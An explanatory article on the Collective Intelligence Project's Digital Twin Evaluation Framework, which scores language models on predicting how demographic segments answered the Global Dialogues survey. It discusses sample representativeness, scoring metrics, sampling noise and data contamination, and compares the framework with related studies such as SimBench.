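# The Collective Intelligence Project's Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

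## The project and the survey behind it

The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework (DTEF) tests how accurately large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predict the survey answers of demographic groups. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit research and development lab, introduced it in December 2025. CIP gives a model a description of a group and some of its past answers, then asks what share of the group will choose each answer to another question. It compares the prediction with the group's actual answers in Global Dialogues, CIP's recurring international survey about AI.

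Organizations have started to ask models how a population would react to a policy or a product. Models nearly always produce a fluent answer, but nothing in the answer shows whether it is right. The leading example in CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* (2025), the post that launched the test, is a government that uses a model to simulate how rural voters would respond to a climate policy. If the model gets those voters wrong, the policy may fail or set off a backlash the government didn't expect. CIP wanted a way to find such errors beforehand, so it tests models on questions that real people have already answered.

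### What a digital twin is

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a jet engine or a city's power grid. Engineers continually update the model to match the original and use it for trials that would be dangerous or expensive on the real system. Language models have recently entered this field too, and *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) examines engineering twins in which a language model plans the work and coordinates other software. CIP instead uses the term for a language model that receives information about a person or a group and answers as they would.

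Engineers can keep correcting their model of an engine against measurements of the real one. A language model standing in for a group of people may get only a short description and a few past answers. It has to fill in the rest from its training, so any check on its accuracy has to come from outside the model.

Digital twins also differ in whether they represent one person or a group. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a project at Columbia University, uses the term for agents that simulate specific individuals, and the lab has built a dataset of more than 2,000 twins based on real people. A twin of a group is instead meant to reproduce how opinion divides within the group. If 60% of a group approve of a policy and 40% oppose it, a model that predicts this split has performed perfectly as a twin of the group, even if it can't predict which members approve. Conversely, individual twins that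 are each right most of the time can still add up to the wrong split if their errors lean in one direction. CIP's posts discuss both kinds of twin, but the DTEF tests only twins of groups.

In the test, a *segment* is a group of participants who share one or more demographic traits, such as urban women aged 18 to 25 in the United States. A segment's *response distribution* is the share of its members who chose each answer option. CIP scores predictions against the *ground truth*, which is the participants' recorded answers. How well these answers represent other people of the same age, sex and country depends on how CIP found its participants.

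### How the project developed

Two undated posts, both apparently from before November 2025, led up to the framework. In one, Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, announced early work on evaluations for digital twins, with Global Dialogues as the ground truth. Agnew wanted public opinion to have a technical effect on AI, beyond reports that developers may or may not read, and hoped the tests would show which communities models systematically misrepresent. Agnew also reported that 36.3% of 1,023 participants said an AI had at some point seemed truly conscious or understanding. Participants from Arabic-speaking regions flatly rejected AI consciousness, while those from Southern Europe were open to it, so a model that had learned only the worldwide average would be wrong about both groups.

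The other post was an essay about AI agents. *There will soon be millions of AI agents working on our behalf* appears to be the follow-up on digital twins that Evan Hadfield, CIP's projects director, promised in *Collective Intelligence with LLMs*, the first post on CIP's Substack. The essay considers a world in which large numbers of AI systems acting for people negotiate and coordinate with one another. It argues that a slight misreading of what a person wants can grow as agents build on each other's work, and that the person's feedback afterwards comes too late to steer the process. It therefore proposes putting a model of the person inside the system to continually judge whether the other agents are still serving that person's preferences, goals and values. CIP calls this model an "Alignment Anchor" in the launch post.

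The essay gives the example of a law phasing out gas-powered vehicles. Each citizen's agent would weigh the cost to the family against the gains in air quality and health, and legislators would see under what conditions their constituents would accept the change.

Such an agent does harm if it misrepresents its owner, so the essay adds a standard called the "Volitional Turing Test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. In CIP's version, the agent passes if its choices reflect a person's will so well that the person could not tell them from their own choices.

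The evaluation CIP then built is much more modest than this. It asks a model to predict the answers of demographic segments, and nobody judges their own twin. CIP reasonably presents it as a first step, but it doesn't lead very directly to the goal. A model could predict every segment's response distribution to the percentage point and still be a poor delegate for any one member of the segment.

The later dates are more certain. The launch post is dated December 6, 2025 in the Collective Intelligence Project's blog archive and is jointly bylined by CIP and Hadfield. CIP's year-end review, *Democracy and AI* (2025), followed on December 26. In it, CIP reported that it had deployed the framework on Weval, its platform for evaluating AI models, where people without technical training can write tests in their own field. No later post in the archive, up to late October 2026, has digital twins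 in its title.

### How CIP collects the answers

Global Dialogues launched publicly at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Each round includes about 1,000 people from 50 to 70 countries. CIP recruits them through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online research, and holds the sessions on Remesh, a platform for live online conversations among hundreds of people.

Prolific recruited the sample using regional quotas, since no list of the world's population exists from which to draw a random sample. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study for Prolific, describes the method. The company grouped countries into regions and gave each region a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population. If 8.5% of people live in Southeast Asia, for example, 8.5% of the sample should come from there. In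 regions where Prolific has many participants, it also balanced the sample by sex and country. Where participants were hard to reach, it opened the places to anyone in the region, first come, first served. Staff monitored the quotas, advertised the study again to groups that lagged, and messaged some people directly.

This procedure controls the regional mix fairly well but controls much less within each region. Where places are filled first come, first served, a single well-connected country could take most of a region's quota. Everyone in the sample has also joined an online research panel, so they differ from many of their neighbors in ways that age and sex quotas cannot correct.

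The questions are available in seven languages, after being machine-translated and checked by people for cultural fit. A session usually lasts about half an hour. Participants answer poll questions with fixed options, write replies to open questions, and vote on other participants' replies, which Remesh translates during the session. Remesh then uses the votes and its own predictive algorithm to rank the open replies by how much agreement they attract. The poll answers are simpler to use in a test like the DTEF, because the share who chose each option can be calculated directly by counting answers.

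CIP's *Global Dialogues* project page lists questions repeated in every round to track change over time, scenarios about how models should behave, and questions from partners such as AI companies, governments and civil society groups. Rounds have covered trust in chatbots, emotional attachment to AI and communication with other species. Prolific supplies the demographic data. The fields relevant to the DTEF include country or region, age, gender, religion, and whether a person lives in an urban or rural area.

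CIP's publicly released data are the definitive source for participant numbers, because the summaries disagree. CIP counted over 10,000 participants in six dialogues in its year-end review, but more than 6,000 in seven dialogues in the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. The best available figures are in a table in *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026), which lists seven rounds of between 971 and 1,280 participants, about 7,500 in all.

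The findings are reported just as loosely. Banks gives 58% as the share of people who trust their AI chatbot, against 30% who trust their elected representatives. In the index, 58% is the share who trust chatbots *more than* their representatives, and in the year-end review it is the share who think AI could make better decisions for them than local representatives would. These are three different claims. Each may be a true result from a different question, but readers can't tell from the summaries.

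### How closely the sample matches the world

Hadfield and Konya's paper is also the most thorough test of whether Global Dialogues resembles the world's population, and its findings are unfavorable. Both researchers are insiders. They state on the project's website that Hadfield works at CIP and Konya at Remesh.

They built the test on *total variation distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Take the share of each group in the sample, $p_i$, and its share in the population, $q_i$. Add up the absolute differences and halve the sum:

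$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose a population consists of three groups with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a sample contains them at 70%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, which add up to 40. This sum is halved because each misplaced person counts twice, once as a surplus and once as a gap, so the distance is 20 points, or 0.20. One fifth of the sample would have to change groups to match the population. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. The measure works equally well for opinions, with answer options in place of demographic groups.

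The Global Representativeness Index is 1 minus this distance, so a higher score is better. The example sample would score 0.80. Hadfield and Konya took their population figures from the United Nations and, for religion, from the Pew Research Center.

Global Dialogues scores well on broad categories, with means over seven rounds of 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.81 for religion. Its mean for country alone is lower, at 0.60. Scores drop further when categories are combined, so that the sample must contain, for instance, the right number of Nigerian women in each age bracket. The table compares these combined scores with those of the World Values Survey, a long-running study that draws random samples within each country.

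| Categories combined | Number of groups | Global Dialogues | Highest possible with 1,000 people | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, gender and age | 2,699 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Country and religion | 1,607 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Country and urban or rural | 449 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

No sample of 1,000 people can score a perfect 1 on the first row. Many of the 2,699 groups make up less than a thousandth of humanity, so a sample that size must either over-represent each of them or leave it out. Hadfield and Konya estimated the highest possible score by simulating ideal samples, and Global Dialogues reaches about 43% of it.

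Analysts can correct a lopsided sample by weighting, that is, by letting each member of a scarce group count for more. The price is precision, because the result then hangs on a few people. Hadfield and Konya express the price as an *effective sample size*, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give equally precise estimates:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N \cdot f}{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

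Here $N$ is the number of participants, $f$ is the fraction of them in a group that also appears in the population data, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the design effect, which grows as the weights become more unequal. An average round has 1,075 participants, but its effective size is 189 for country, gender and age, and about 96 for country and urban or rural residence.

The design effect for country, gender and age is 3.04, which by itself would leave about 350 people, not 189. To get 189, $f$ must be only a little over one half, so nearly half the participants matched no group in the population data. By the same arithmetic, almost everyone matched a group for urban and rural residence. The mismatch therefore probably comes from how the survey and the UN tables classify age or gender, though Hadfield and Konya do not discuss it. If so, the score of 0.34 is also somewhat too low, because the index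 counts every unmatched participant as misplaced.

The World Values Survey averages about 57,600 people per wave, and its effective size for country, gender and age is 5,695, thirty times that of Global Dialogues. But it covers only around 40 countries per wave, compared with 59 for Global Dialogues, and missing whole countries sharply lowers its score on a worldwide index. Surveys with a narrower scope can have both a high score and a large effective size. Afrobarometer, measured only against the African countries it covers, scores 0.53 with an effective size above 16,000.

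The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) called the Global Dialogues data "highly representative" in its launch post, and elsewhere told a reader that one round was a "stratified representative sample". These descriptions are accurate for gender and continent, but not for the combination of country, gender and age. The data scores below 0.4 on that combination, which is "Poor" on the scale Hadfield and Konya propose in their paper.

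They give three reasons not to be too alarmed. First, the ceiling is 0.79, not 1, and even the far larger World Values Survey scores lower. Second, a survey may have good reason to depart from the world's proportions, for example if it is meant to compare particular countries. Third, they consider the 43% more informative than the raw score. The ceiling explains the gap between 1 and 0.79 but not the larger one between 0.79 and 0.34, and 43% of what is achievable is not reassuring. The second reason helps the DTEF most, because the DTEF compares a model with one segment at a time and so doesn't need the segments to be present in the right proportions. It does need enough people in each segment, and those people need to resemble the rest of their group.

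The sample is thin. Its 1,075 participants come from 59 countries, an average of 18 per country, and dividing those 18 by gender and six age brackets leaves one or two people in each cell. Some countries supply many more, and broader segments such as a whole region are much larger, but a segment as narrow as CIP's example of young urban American women could easily rest on a handful of answers. The index also cannot show whether participants resemble the groups they come from. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that a sample can have perfect proportions and still mislead if the people who took part are not typical of their groups.

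Both problems are worst for rural people. The design effect is 11.41 for country and urban or rural residence, nearly four times that for country, gender and age. Hadfield and Konya attribute this to a severe shortage of rural participants in online surveys. In CIP's leading example, a government wants to simulate the reaction of rural voters. Global Dialogues has few answers from rural people to check such a model against, and those come from people who signed up for an online research panel.

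## How the prediction test works

Each test starts from a *blueprint*, a file that describes a segment to the model and sets the question it has to answer. The term comes from Weval, the platform on which CIP runs the DTEF. Weval's README describes a blueprint as a structured text file of tests, which the platform runs on different models. People who write ordinary Weval blueprints have to decide what a good answer should contain, but CIP can build the DTEF's blueprints from the Global Dialogues data because the survey participants have already supplied the right answers.

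### From survey answers to a prompt

The Collective Intelligence Project explains the procedure with a question about emotional bonds. The model first gets a demographic profile, here urban women in the United States aged 18 to 25, along with some of this segment's answers. In the example, 70% of the women found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and 40% were neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then has to predict how the same women answered a question that the prompt leaves out: how acceptable is it to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot? It must give a percentage for every answer option, such as 50% for "completely acceptable" and 30% for "somewhat acceptable". CIP compares these percentages with the segment's real response distribution. (The figures only illustrate the format. CIP does not present them as survey results.)

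A chatbot is like a pet in some ways and like a fictional character in others, so the model has to infer which of the two earlier answers better predicts the new one. The task would be much easier if the prompt included, say, the segment's views on AI companions, because the model could nearly copy them. The launch post doesn't say how many past answers a prompt contains or how CIP picks them, which makes a score hard to interpret.

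Researchers also get response distributions from models in other ways. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, 2026) had a model answer each question 500 times as a member of the group and counted the answers. Cao, Liu and colleagues (*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, 2025) had models pick an option by letter and recorded the probability of each letter. Asking for percentages is cheaper than the first method and, unlike the second, works with commercial models whose makers hide the probabilities. It may also reduce stereotyping, according to *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), because the model doesn't have to come up with one "typical" member of the group.

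A model that can describe a group may be bad at playing one of its members. When Williams and colleagues told a small model to answer as a liberal, on 17 of 193 questions all its usable answers were identical. An organization that wants simulated people to interview, and not just a table of percentages, would need to test separately how well the model plays individual members.

### Accuracy, adaptability and representativeness

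CIP wants to know three things about a model. *Accuracy* is the simplest: the predicted percentages should be close to the real ones. *Adaptability* means that the model improves its prediction when it learns more about the group. *Representativeness* means that it predicts all groups about equally well. (In Hadfield and Konya's index, the same word refers to how well a sample matches a population.)

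To measure adaptability, CIP would have to ask the model each question at least twice, with and without the segment's past answers, and see whether those answers reduce the error. The extra information may not help. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that its simulated estimates of Donald Trump's job approval got worse in a setup that added data about the respondents, and that a better model did not reliably help either. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. But DAPLab, which does not sell surveys, also found that richer descriptions could do harm, by skewing the twins' answers in a progressive direction. Both tested twins of individuals, though, and a group's answers to related questions may help a model more than personal details do.

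Even if the error does fall, the model may have learned nothing about the group, because the extra answers could just show it how people in general respond to questions on the subject. Cao and colleagues tested for this by asking models to predict one country's answers to the World Values Survey while naming a different, randomly chosen country in the prompt. The change made almost no difference to Vicuna, a small open model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it averaged 0.749 with the right country and 0.748 with the wrong one. The gap was only slightly larger for the largest model in the study, which scored 0.701 and 0.691. These models are small and old by today's standards, and current ones may respond much more to the group they are given. CIP could check by swapping in another segment's past answers. If the error stayed the same, the model would not be using the answers to learn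 about the group.

Representativeness needs a separate score for each segment, because a low average error can hide very bad predictions for a few segments. It also has to be considered together with accuracy, since a model that is equally wrong about everyone would pass.

### Scoring a prediction

CIP's launch post does not give the formula for turning two sets of percentages into a score, and CIP left technical details for later announcements. Weval mostly scores written replies, either by having a language model check them against a rubric or by measuring how close they are in meaning to an ideal answer. Neither method suits a list of percentages, so the formula can't be inferred from them.

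Total variation distance is a plausible candidate, since Hadfield and Konya chose it for their index of survey samples. They rejected a common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, partly because it has no upper limit and fails when a share is zero. In a prediction test, a model that gave 0% to an option that even one participant chose would get an infinite penalty. The measures below are illustrations, and CIP may use a different one.

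In this invented example, a model predicts how a segment will answer the chatbot question on a four-point scale. The last two rows show the scores two much cruder guesses would get.

| | Completely acceptable | Somewhat acceptable | Somewhat unacceptable | Completely unacceptable | Total variation distance | Order-aware distance (answer steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment's real answers | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | – | – |
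| Model's prediction | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Copy of the whole sample's answers | 45% | 30% | 17% | 8% | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The model's prediction is off by 10, 0, 5 and 5 points, which gives a total variation distance of 0.10. This measure ignores the order of the options. If a model wrongly moves 10% of the segment from "completely acceptable" to "somewhat acceptable", it gets the same score as if it had moved them to "completely unacceptable", which is a far worse mistake. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, counts how many steps along the scale the answers have to move:

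$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

Here $F(k)$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ or an earlier one. These running totals are 50%, 80% and 95% for the real answers, and 40%, 70% and 90% for the model's prediction. The gaps of 10, 10 and 5 points add up to 25 points, or 0.25, so the prediction is off by a quarter of a step per answer on average. The small mistake above gives a distance of 0.10 and the large one 0.30. Williams and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options and total variation distance for the rest. They divide the Wasserstein distance by the number of steps between the two ends of the scale, so that both measures run from 0 to 1. The model's 0.25 would become 0.08.

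The model's score of 0.10 is much better than the 0.30 for equal shares, so its prediction evidently reflects something about how people answer this question. But using the whole sample's answers as the prediction for the segment would have scored 0.05, half the model's error, so the model's prediction adds nothing here to the overall result. It is also misleading about how the segment differs, because the model predicted that the segment would be less accepting of such bonds than the whole sample, when it is actually a little more accepting.

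The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the whole sample's answers exist only if somebody has already run the survey. On a new question, a model that gets the general level of opinion roughly right could still be useful. But CIP wants to know whether models understand specific groups, and a model that can't beat the overall result has not shown that it does. Without such a baseline, progress is easy to misread. Cao and colleagues trained Vicuna further on survey results, which raised its average score from 0.749 to 0.808. With the wrong country in the prompt, the trained model still reached 0.789, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on naming the right country.

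### Noise in small segments

The segment's recorded answers come from the few members who happened to take part, and a different few would have answered somewhat differently. Because of this sampling noise, even a model that exactly predicted the distribution of opinion among all young urban women in the United States would miss the recorded percentages. The example ignores this noise and treats the recorded answers as the truth about the group.

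The size of the miss follows from the number of respondents, $n$. If a share $p_i$ of the whole group would choose an option, the share in a random sample varies around it with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$. A normally distributed quantity lies about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean on average. Adding this up over the options and halving the sum gives the expected total variation distance of a perfect prediction:

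$$E[\mathrm{TVD}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}} \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For a group whose true split is 50/30/15/5, this is about $0.61/\sqrt{n}$. A perfect prediction would miss by an average of 0.06 with 100 respondents, 0.12 with 25, and 0.14 with 18, the average number per country in a round of Global Dialogues.

A model that was equally accurate about two groups would thus appear to be twice as wrong about the one with a quarter as many respondents. Noise can also hide real errors. In a segment of 100 people, the flawed prediction from the table would score about 0.12 on average, the same as a perfect prediction in a segment of 25. Asking more questions does not solve the problem, because noise can only push a perfect prediction's score up from zero. Over many questions like this one, the average would settle near 0.12. Groups with few respondents in the survey, such as rural people,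 will tend to look badly represented however good the model is, because small samples measure their views imprecisely.

CIP could set a minimum segment size. In this example, a segment needs about 150 people to bring the noise below 0.05. In a round of roughly 1,000 people, that minimum would rule out nearly every segment narrower than a region or a broad age group.

A less drastic option is to pool data. CIP could merge neighboring age brackets, or combine several rounds for the questions it repeats, provided opinion hasn't shifted in between. *Introduction to Mister P* describes another technique survey researchers use, multilevel regression and poststratification. They first fit a statistical model to all the individual answers to estimate opinion in each narrow subgroup, and then weight those estimates. In the first step, the estimates for small subgroups draw on data from larger, similar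 ones. This is fine for estimating public opinion but risky for testing a language model, because it tends to pull the estimates for small groups toward the general pattern. The "ground truth" would then favor any model that predicts average opinions for everyone.

Error bars would at least show how large the sampling error is for small segments. If 50% of a segment choose an option, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way with 25 respondents, and 10 points with 100. CIP plans a leaderboard of models, and many differences between models ranked next to each other might be smaller than their margins of error.

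A noise-adjusted score compares the model with the best result anyone could expect. Hadfield and Konya similarly compared each survey's score with that of simulated ideal samples. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an example for individuals, in which researchers built twins of over 1,000 people from interviews. People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the people's consistency and got a relative accuracy of 85%.

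Subtracting the expected noise from total variation distance can greatly underestimate the real error. In a segment of 25, the flawed prediction would score about 0.16, and subtracting the expected noise of 0.12 leaves 0.04, when the real error is 0.10. A score based on squared differences would avoid this, because its expected value is exactly the real error plus the expected noise.

In the DTEF, the same people supply both the past answers in the prompt and the answers to be predicted. If the 25 women in a segment happen to be unusually fond of technology, their past answers may reveal this. The model could then do better than the expected noise should allow by predicting these particular women instead of the group they represent, and this would look like adaptability.

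### Published answers in the training data

In the DTEF, an "unseen" question is one that the prompt leaves out, but the model may have been trained on it. Global Dialogues data are public, and Hadfield and Konya's code repository links to them. AI companies train models on large amounts of public text, and a model that had memorized the results would score well without being any better at predicting new ones. Weval could add to the risk because it puts all blueprints in its public library into the public domain, and a DTEF blueprint published there could expose the segment's answers along with the questions.

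Cao and colleagues' results suggest that even partial exposure to a survey affects a model's score. They trained Vicuna on some of the survey's questions, using answers only from countries outside Africa, and then tested it on African countries. It scored 0.859 on the questions it had trained on but only 0.767 on new ones, barely above its 0.749 before training.

A model is more likely to have picked up headline results from reports and news stories than the answers of one narrow segment, which someone would have to calculate from the raw data. Comparing the model with the whole sample's answers would therefore remove part of its unfair advantage. Better still, CIP could test models on each new round of Global Dialogues before releasing the data. CIP is well placed to do this because it keeps running new rounds, while researchers who rely on the World Values Survey wait years for the next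 one.

### How answers go together

The DTEF scores each question separately, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict how answers to different questions go together. Suppose half of a segment trusts chatbots and half wants strict regulation of AI. The two halves could be the same people or two opposing camps, and a model could predict both percentages perfectly without distinguishing between these cases. The difference matters a great deal to a government looking for a compromise.

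Williams and colleagues tested whether models capture such patterns. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. They compared two ways of making Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer like each group. One was a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that were each trained on posts from Reddit forums for one group, such as AskAGerman. The model strongly favored options near the end of the list, so the researchers reversed the order in half of the 500 repetitions, a precaution CIP could also take.

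Williams and colleagues first measured the average distance between the simulated and real response distributions. If groups that care more about family also show more respect for authority, the two questions are correlated across the groups. The researchers calculated this correlation for every pair of questions with ordered options, once from the human answers and once from the simulated ones, and checked how closely the two sets of correlations agreed. They repeated the comparison for 12 broad topics. They shuffled the human averages among the groups to get a lower limit, and compared two random halves of the human data to get an upper limit.

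| | Average distance on single questions (0 is best) | Agreement on correlations between questions (1 is best) | Agreement on correlations between topics (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.198 | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompt | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Shuffled human answers | – | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the human data | – | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT was closer than the persona prompt to the human answers on single questions, and it won for eight of the ten groups. It did worse on the pattern of correlations, and for topics it did no better than shuffled answers. The persona prompt did better on correlations, but its score of 0.158 is far nearer to chance than to the 0.999 that human data can reach. The study shows that the method with the better percentages can have the worse correlations. A test like the DTEF would have ranked OpinionGPT first, which is the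 wrong order for anyone who cares about how opinions fit together. The study doesn't show that a model can get every percentage right and the correlations wrong, because neither method matched the single questions exactly. It also used only one base model, with 3.8 billion parameters, and larger models may do much better.

CIP could run the same check on predictions it already collects, because the method needs only each segment's average answers. It would have to ask the same questions about enough segments. The check still would not show whether the people who trust chatbots are the ones who want regulation. To find that out, CIP would have to ask models to predict combinations of answers, such as the share of a segment that holds both views, and score those predictions against the individual records in Global Dialogues.

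## Which groups models predict well and badly

CIP's posts on the DTEF do not yet report which groups models predict well or badly. CIP announced a leaderboard of models in its launch post and said in its year-end review that it planned to run the test across regions in 2026. Neither post gives a score for any model or segment. The World Association for Public Opinion Research scheduled a webinar by Hadfield on the framework for February 25, 2026, but CIP's description of the talk repeats the launch post and contains no results. If CIP has released scores, they are most likely on Weval or the framework's website.

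Agnew's post gives a "cultural divergence" of 0.327 for people who doubt that AI is conscious and 0.239 for people who have felt that it might be. These values describe how much people's own answers varied between cultures. They don't measure a model's errors, and neither does the finding that 56.6% of participants trust AI chatbots, so none of these numbers can substitute for the missing scores.

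The evidence on groups therefore comes from studies that used other surveys. Researchers have compared models' answers with survey results since at least 2023, when Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used American opinion polls in OpinionQA. Esin Durmus and colleagues made the comparison across countries with GlobalOpinionQA. Both datasets are now part of a much larger benchmark that closely resembles the DTEF.

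### Religion and politics are harder than age and gender

For that benchmark, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries and tested 45 models. As in the DTEF, a chatbot reads a description of a group and gives a percentage for every answer option. Unlike in the DTEF, it sees none of the group's past answers. The score compares the prediction with a guess of equal shares:

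$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the real distribution, $Q$ the prediction and $U$ equal shares for all options. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than equal shares scores 0. Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people's real answers are evenly split. The invented prediction for the chatbot question, which missed by 0.10 where equal shares missed by 0.30, would score 67. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, GPT-4.1 averaged 34.6, and ten models scored below zero.

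Hu and colleagues compared groups using questions from five large opinion surveys. The models predicted the general population's answers and then the answers of people who share one trait, such as an age bracket. The table shows how much the score changed from the first task to the second.

| Trait that defines the group | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 | −11.50 to −8.32 |
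| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 | −6.25 to −3.69 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 | −5.99 to −3.67 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 | −5.74 to −3.28 |
| Urban or rural residence | −3.17 | −3.99 to −2.35 |
| Employment status | −3.03 | −3.85 to −2.21 |
| Education | −2.55 | −3.54 to −1.56 |
| Marital status | −1.80 | −2.67 to −0.93 |
| Age | −1.50 | −2.35 to −0.65 |
| Gender | −1.24 | −1.96 to −0.52 |

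The losses are fairly small. If predicting equal shares for every answer gives a total variation distance of 0.30, a loss of 9.91 points adds about 0.03 to the model's distance, so the model puts another 3% of the group on the wrong answer. The best model's overall score is 59 points short of perfect, so most of what models get wrong about a religious group is probably what they get wrong about people in general. Hu and colleagues describe the losses as a likely upper bound because they chose questions on which groups differ most.

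The table gives one loss per trait, so it doesn't show which groups the models predict badly. The loss for religion could come from misjudging devout people or people who never attend a service, and the loss of 3.17 for residence could come mainly from rural groups, mainly from urban ones or from both. The table also doesn't show what kind of error the models made. A model would lose points on these questions if it ignored the description and repeated the national result, or if it exaggerated the difference between devout people and everyone else.

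CIP's example segments may miss some of the groups that models predict worst. The launch post lists region, age, religion and urban or rural environment as examples of what a profile contains, and its sample segments add gender. Age and gender are the two easiest traits in the table. CIP's examples don't include religious practice, political ideology or income, which are three of the four hardest. A model could do equally well on every segment based on CIP's examples and still do much worse for very religious or poor people.

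### Twins of individual people

Studies of individual twins find some of the same weak spots. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025, later retitled *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 studies on a panel of Americans and their digital twins. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

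Peng and colleagues calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, and random answers scored 0.629. In an earlier study with other tasks, people who answered the same questions twice matched their own answers with an accuracy of 0.817. Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which averaged only 0.197. Correlation shows whether people who answer higher than others have twins who also answer higher than other twins.

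The twins' correlation is weak, but it isn't easy to beat. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal data, and it needed about 180 participants' answers to the new question to match the twins, which needed none. The twins were less useful for estimating the population's average answer, which they missed by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten people would do as well. Basing the twins on all 500 answers instead of 14 demographic facts raised the correlation but did not improve the estimate of the average.

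The twins in Peng and colleagues' study were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Income, politics and religious practice are also near the top of SimBench's list, although its design is quite different. Education stands out less in SimBench.

Part of this pattern, however, may come from how accuracy is measured. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin that always answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is perfectly accurate for a person who also answers 3, but only 0.5 accurate for someone who answers 1 or 5. People with moderate views presumably choose middling answers more often, so twins that favor such answers would score higher for them even if the model captured their views no better than anyone else's. This can't so easily explain why twins are more accurate for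 richer and better-educated people. Those groups might answer more consistently, which would make them easier to predict, but checking this would require repeat answers from each group.

Correlations also varied by topic. They were particularly low for political questions and higher for questions about how people deal with technology, which is encouraging for a test built on a survey about AI. But the twins viewed technology too favorably. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts did and found online targeting less intrusive. A model with this bias could rank segments correctly by openness to AI and still overstate approval in every segment.

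Such an error can affect everyone alike. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), a study of trust in health care, found that the twins' answers clustered around the middle of the scale. On two questions, the twins expressed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than people did. Yet they reproduced the main pattern in the human data, which was that people answered much alike across age, gender and education groups. Such twins might pass CIP's test of representativeness but would fail on accuracy.

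*SocioBench* (2025) covers far more people, with 481,629 respondents from over 30 countries in the International Social Survey Programme and more than 40 facts about each. Models that had to predict an individual's exact answer got 30–40% right. This can't be compared with Peng and colleagues' 75%, which gives credit for near misses, and it is less damning than it sounds. Take a segment that splits 50/30/15/5 over four options, and a model that knows this split exactly but nothing else about the members. If it hands out answers in the right proportions, it matches a given member with a probability of

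$$0.50^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.365$$

or 36.5%. It could raise this to 50% by giving everyone the most popular answer, and its picture of the group would then be badly wrong. An improvement in predicting individuals can thus be a setback in predicting the group.

### Countries and regions

Many people expect models to predict Americans best because so much of their training text is American, and SimBench gives this some support. The scores below are for predictions of each survey's general population.

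| Survey | Where the participants live | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | United States | 67.2 | 64.3 | 60.9 |
| Afrobarometer | Africa | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.7 |
| European Social Survey | Europe | 44.5 | 39.9 | 32.3 |
| Latinobarómetro | Latin America | 19.6 | 2.2 | 5.2 |

All three models predict the American survey best, by a wide margin. But they do slightly better on Africa than on Europe, so the results don't split simply between rich Western countries and the rest. GPT-4.1's predictions for Latin America are barely better than guessing that every answer is equally common.

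The surveys ask different questions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of where people live. The score also depends on how evenly people's answers are spread, because when opinion is close to evenly split, equal shares are already a good guess and a model has little room to improve on them. OpinionQA has been public since 2023, so models have had more chance to learn its results. Hu and colleagues asked every question in English, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would do in Spanish or Swahili.

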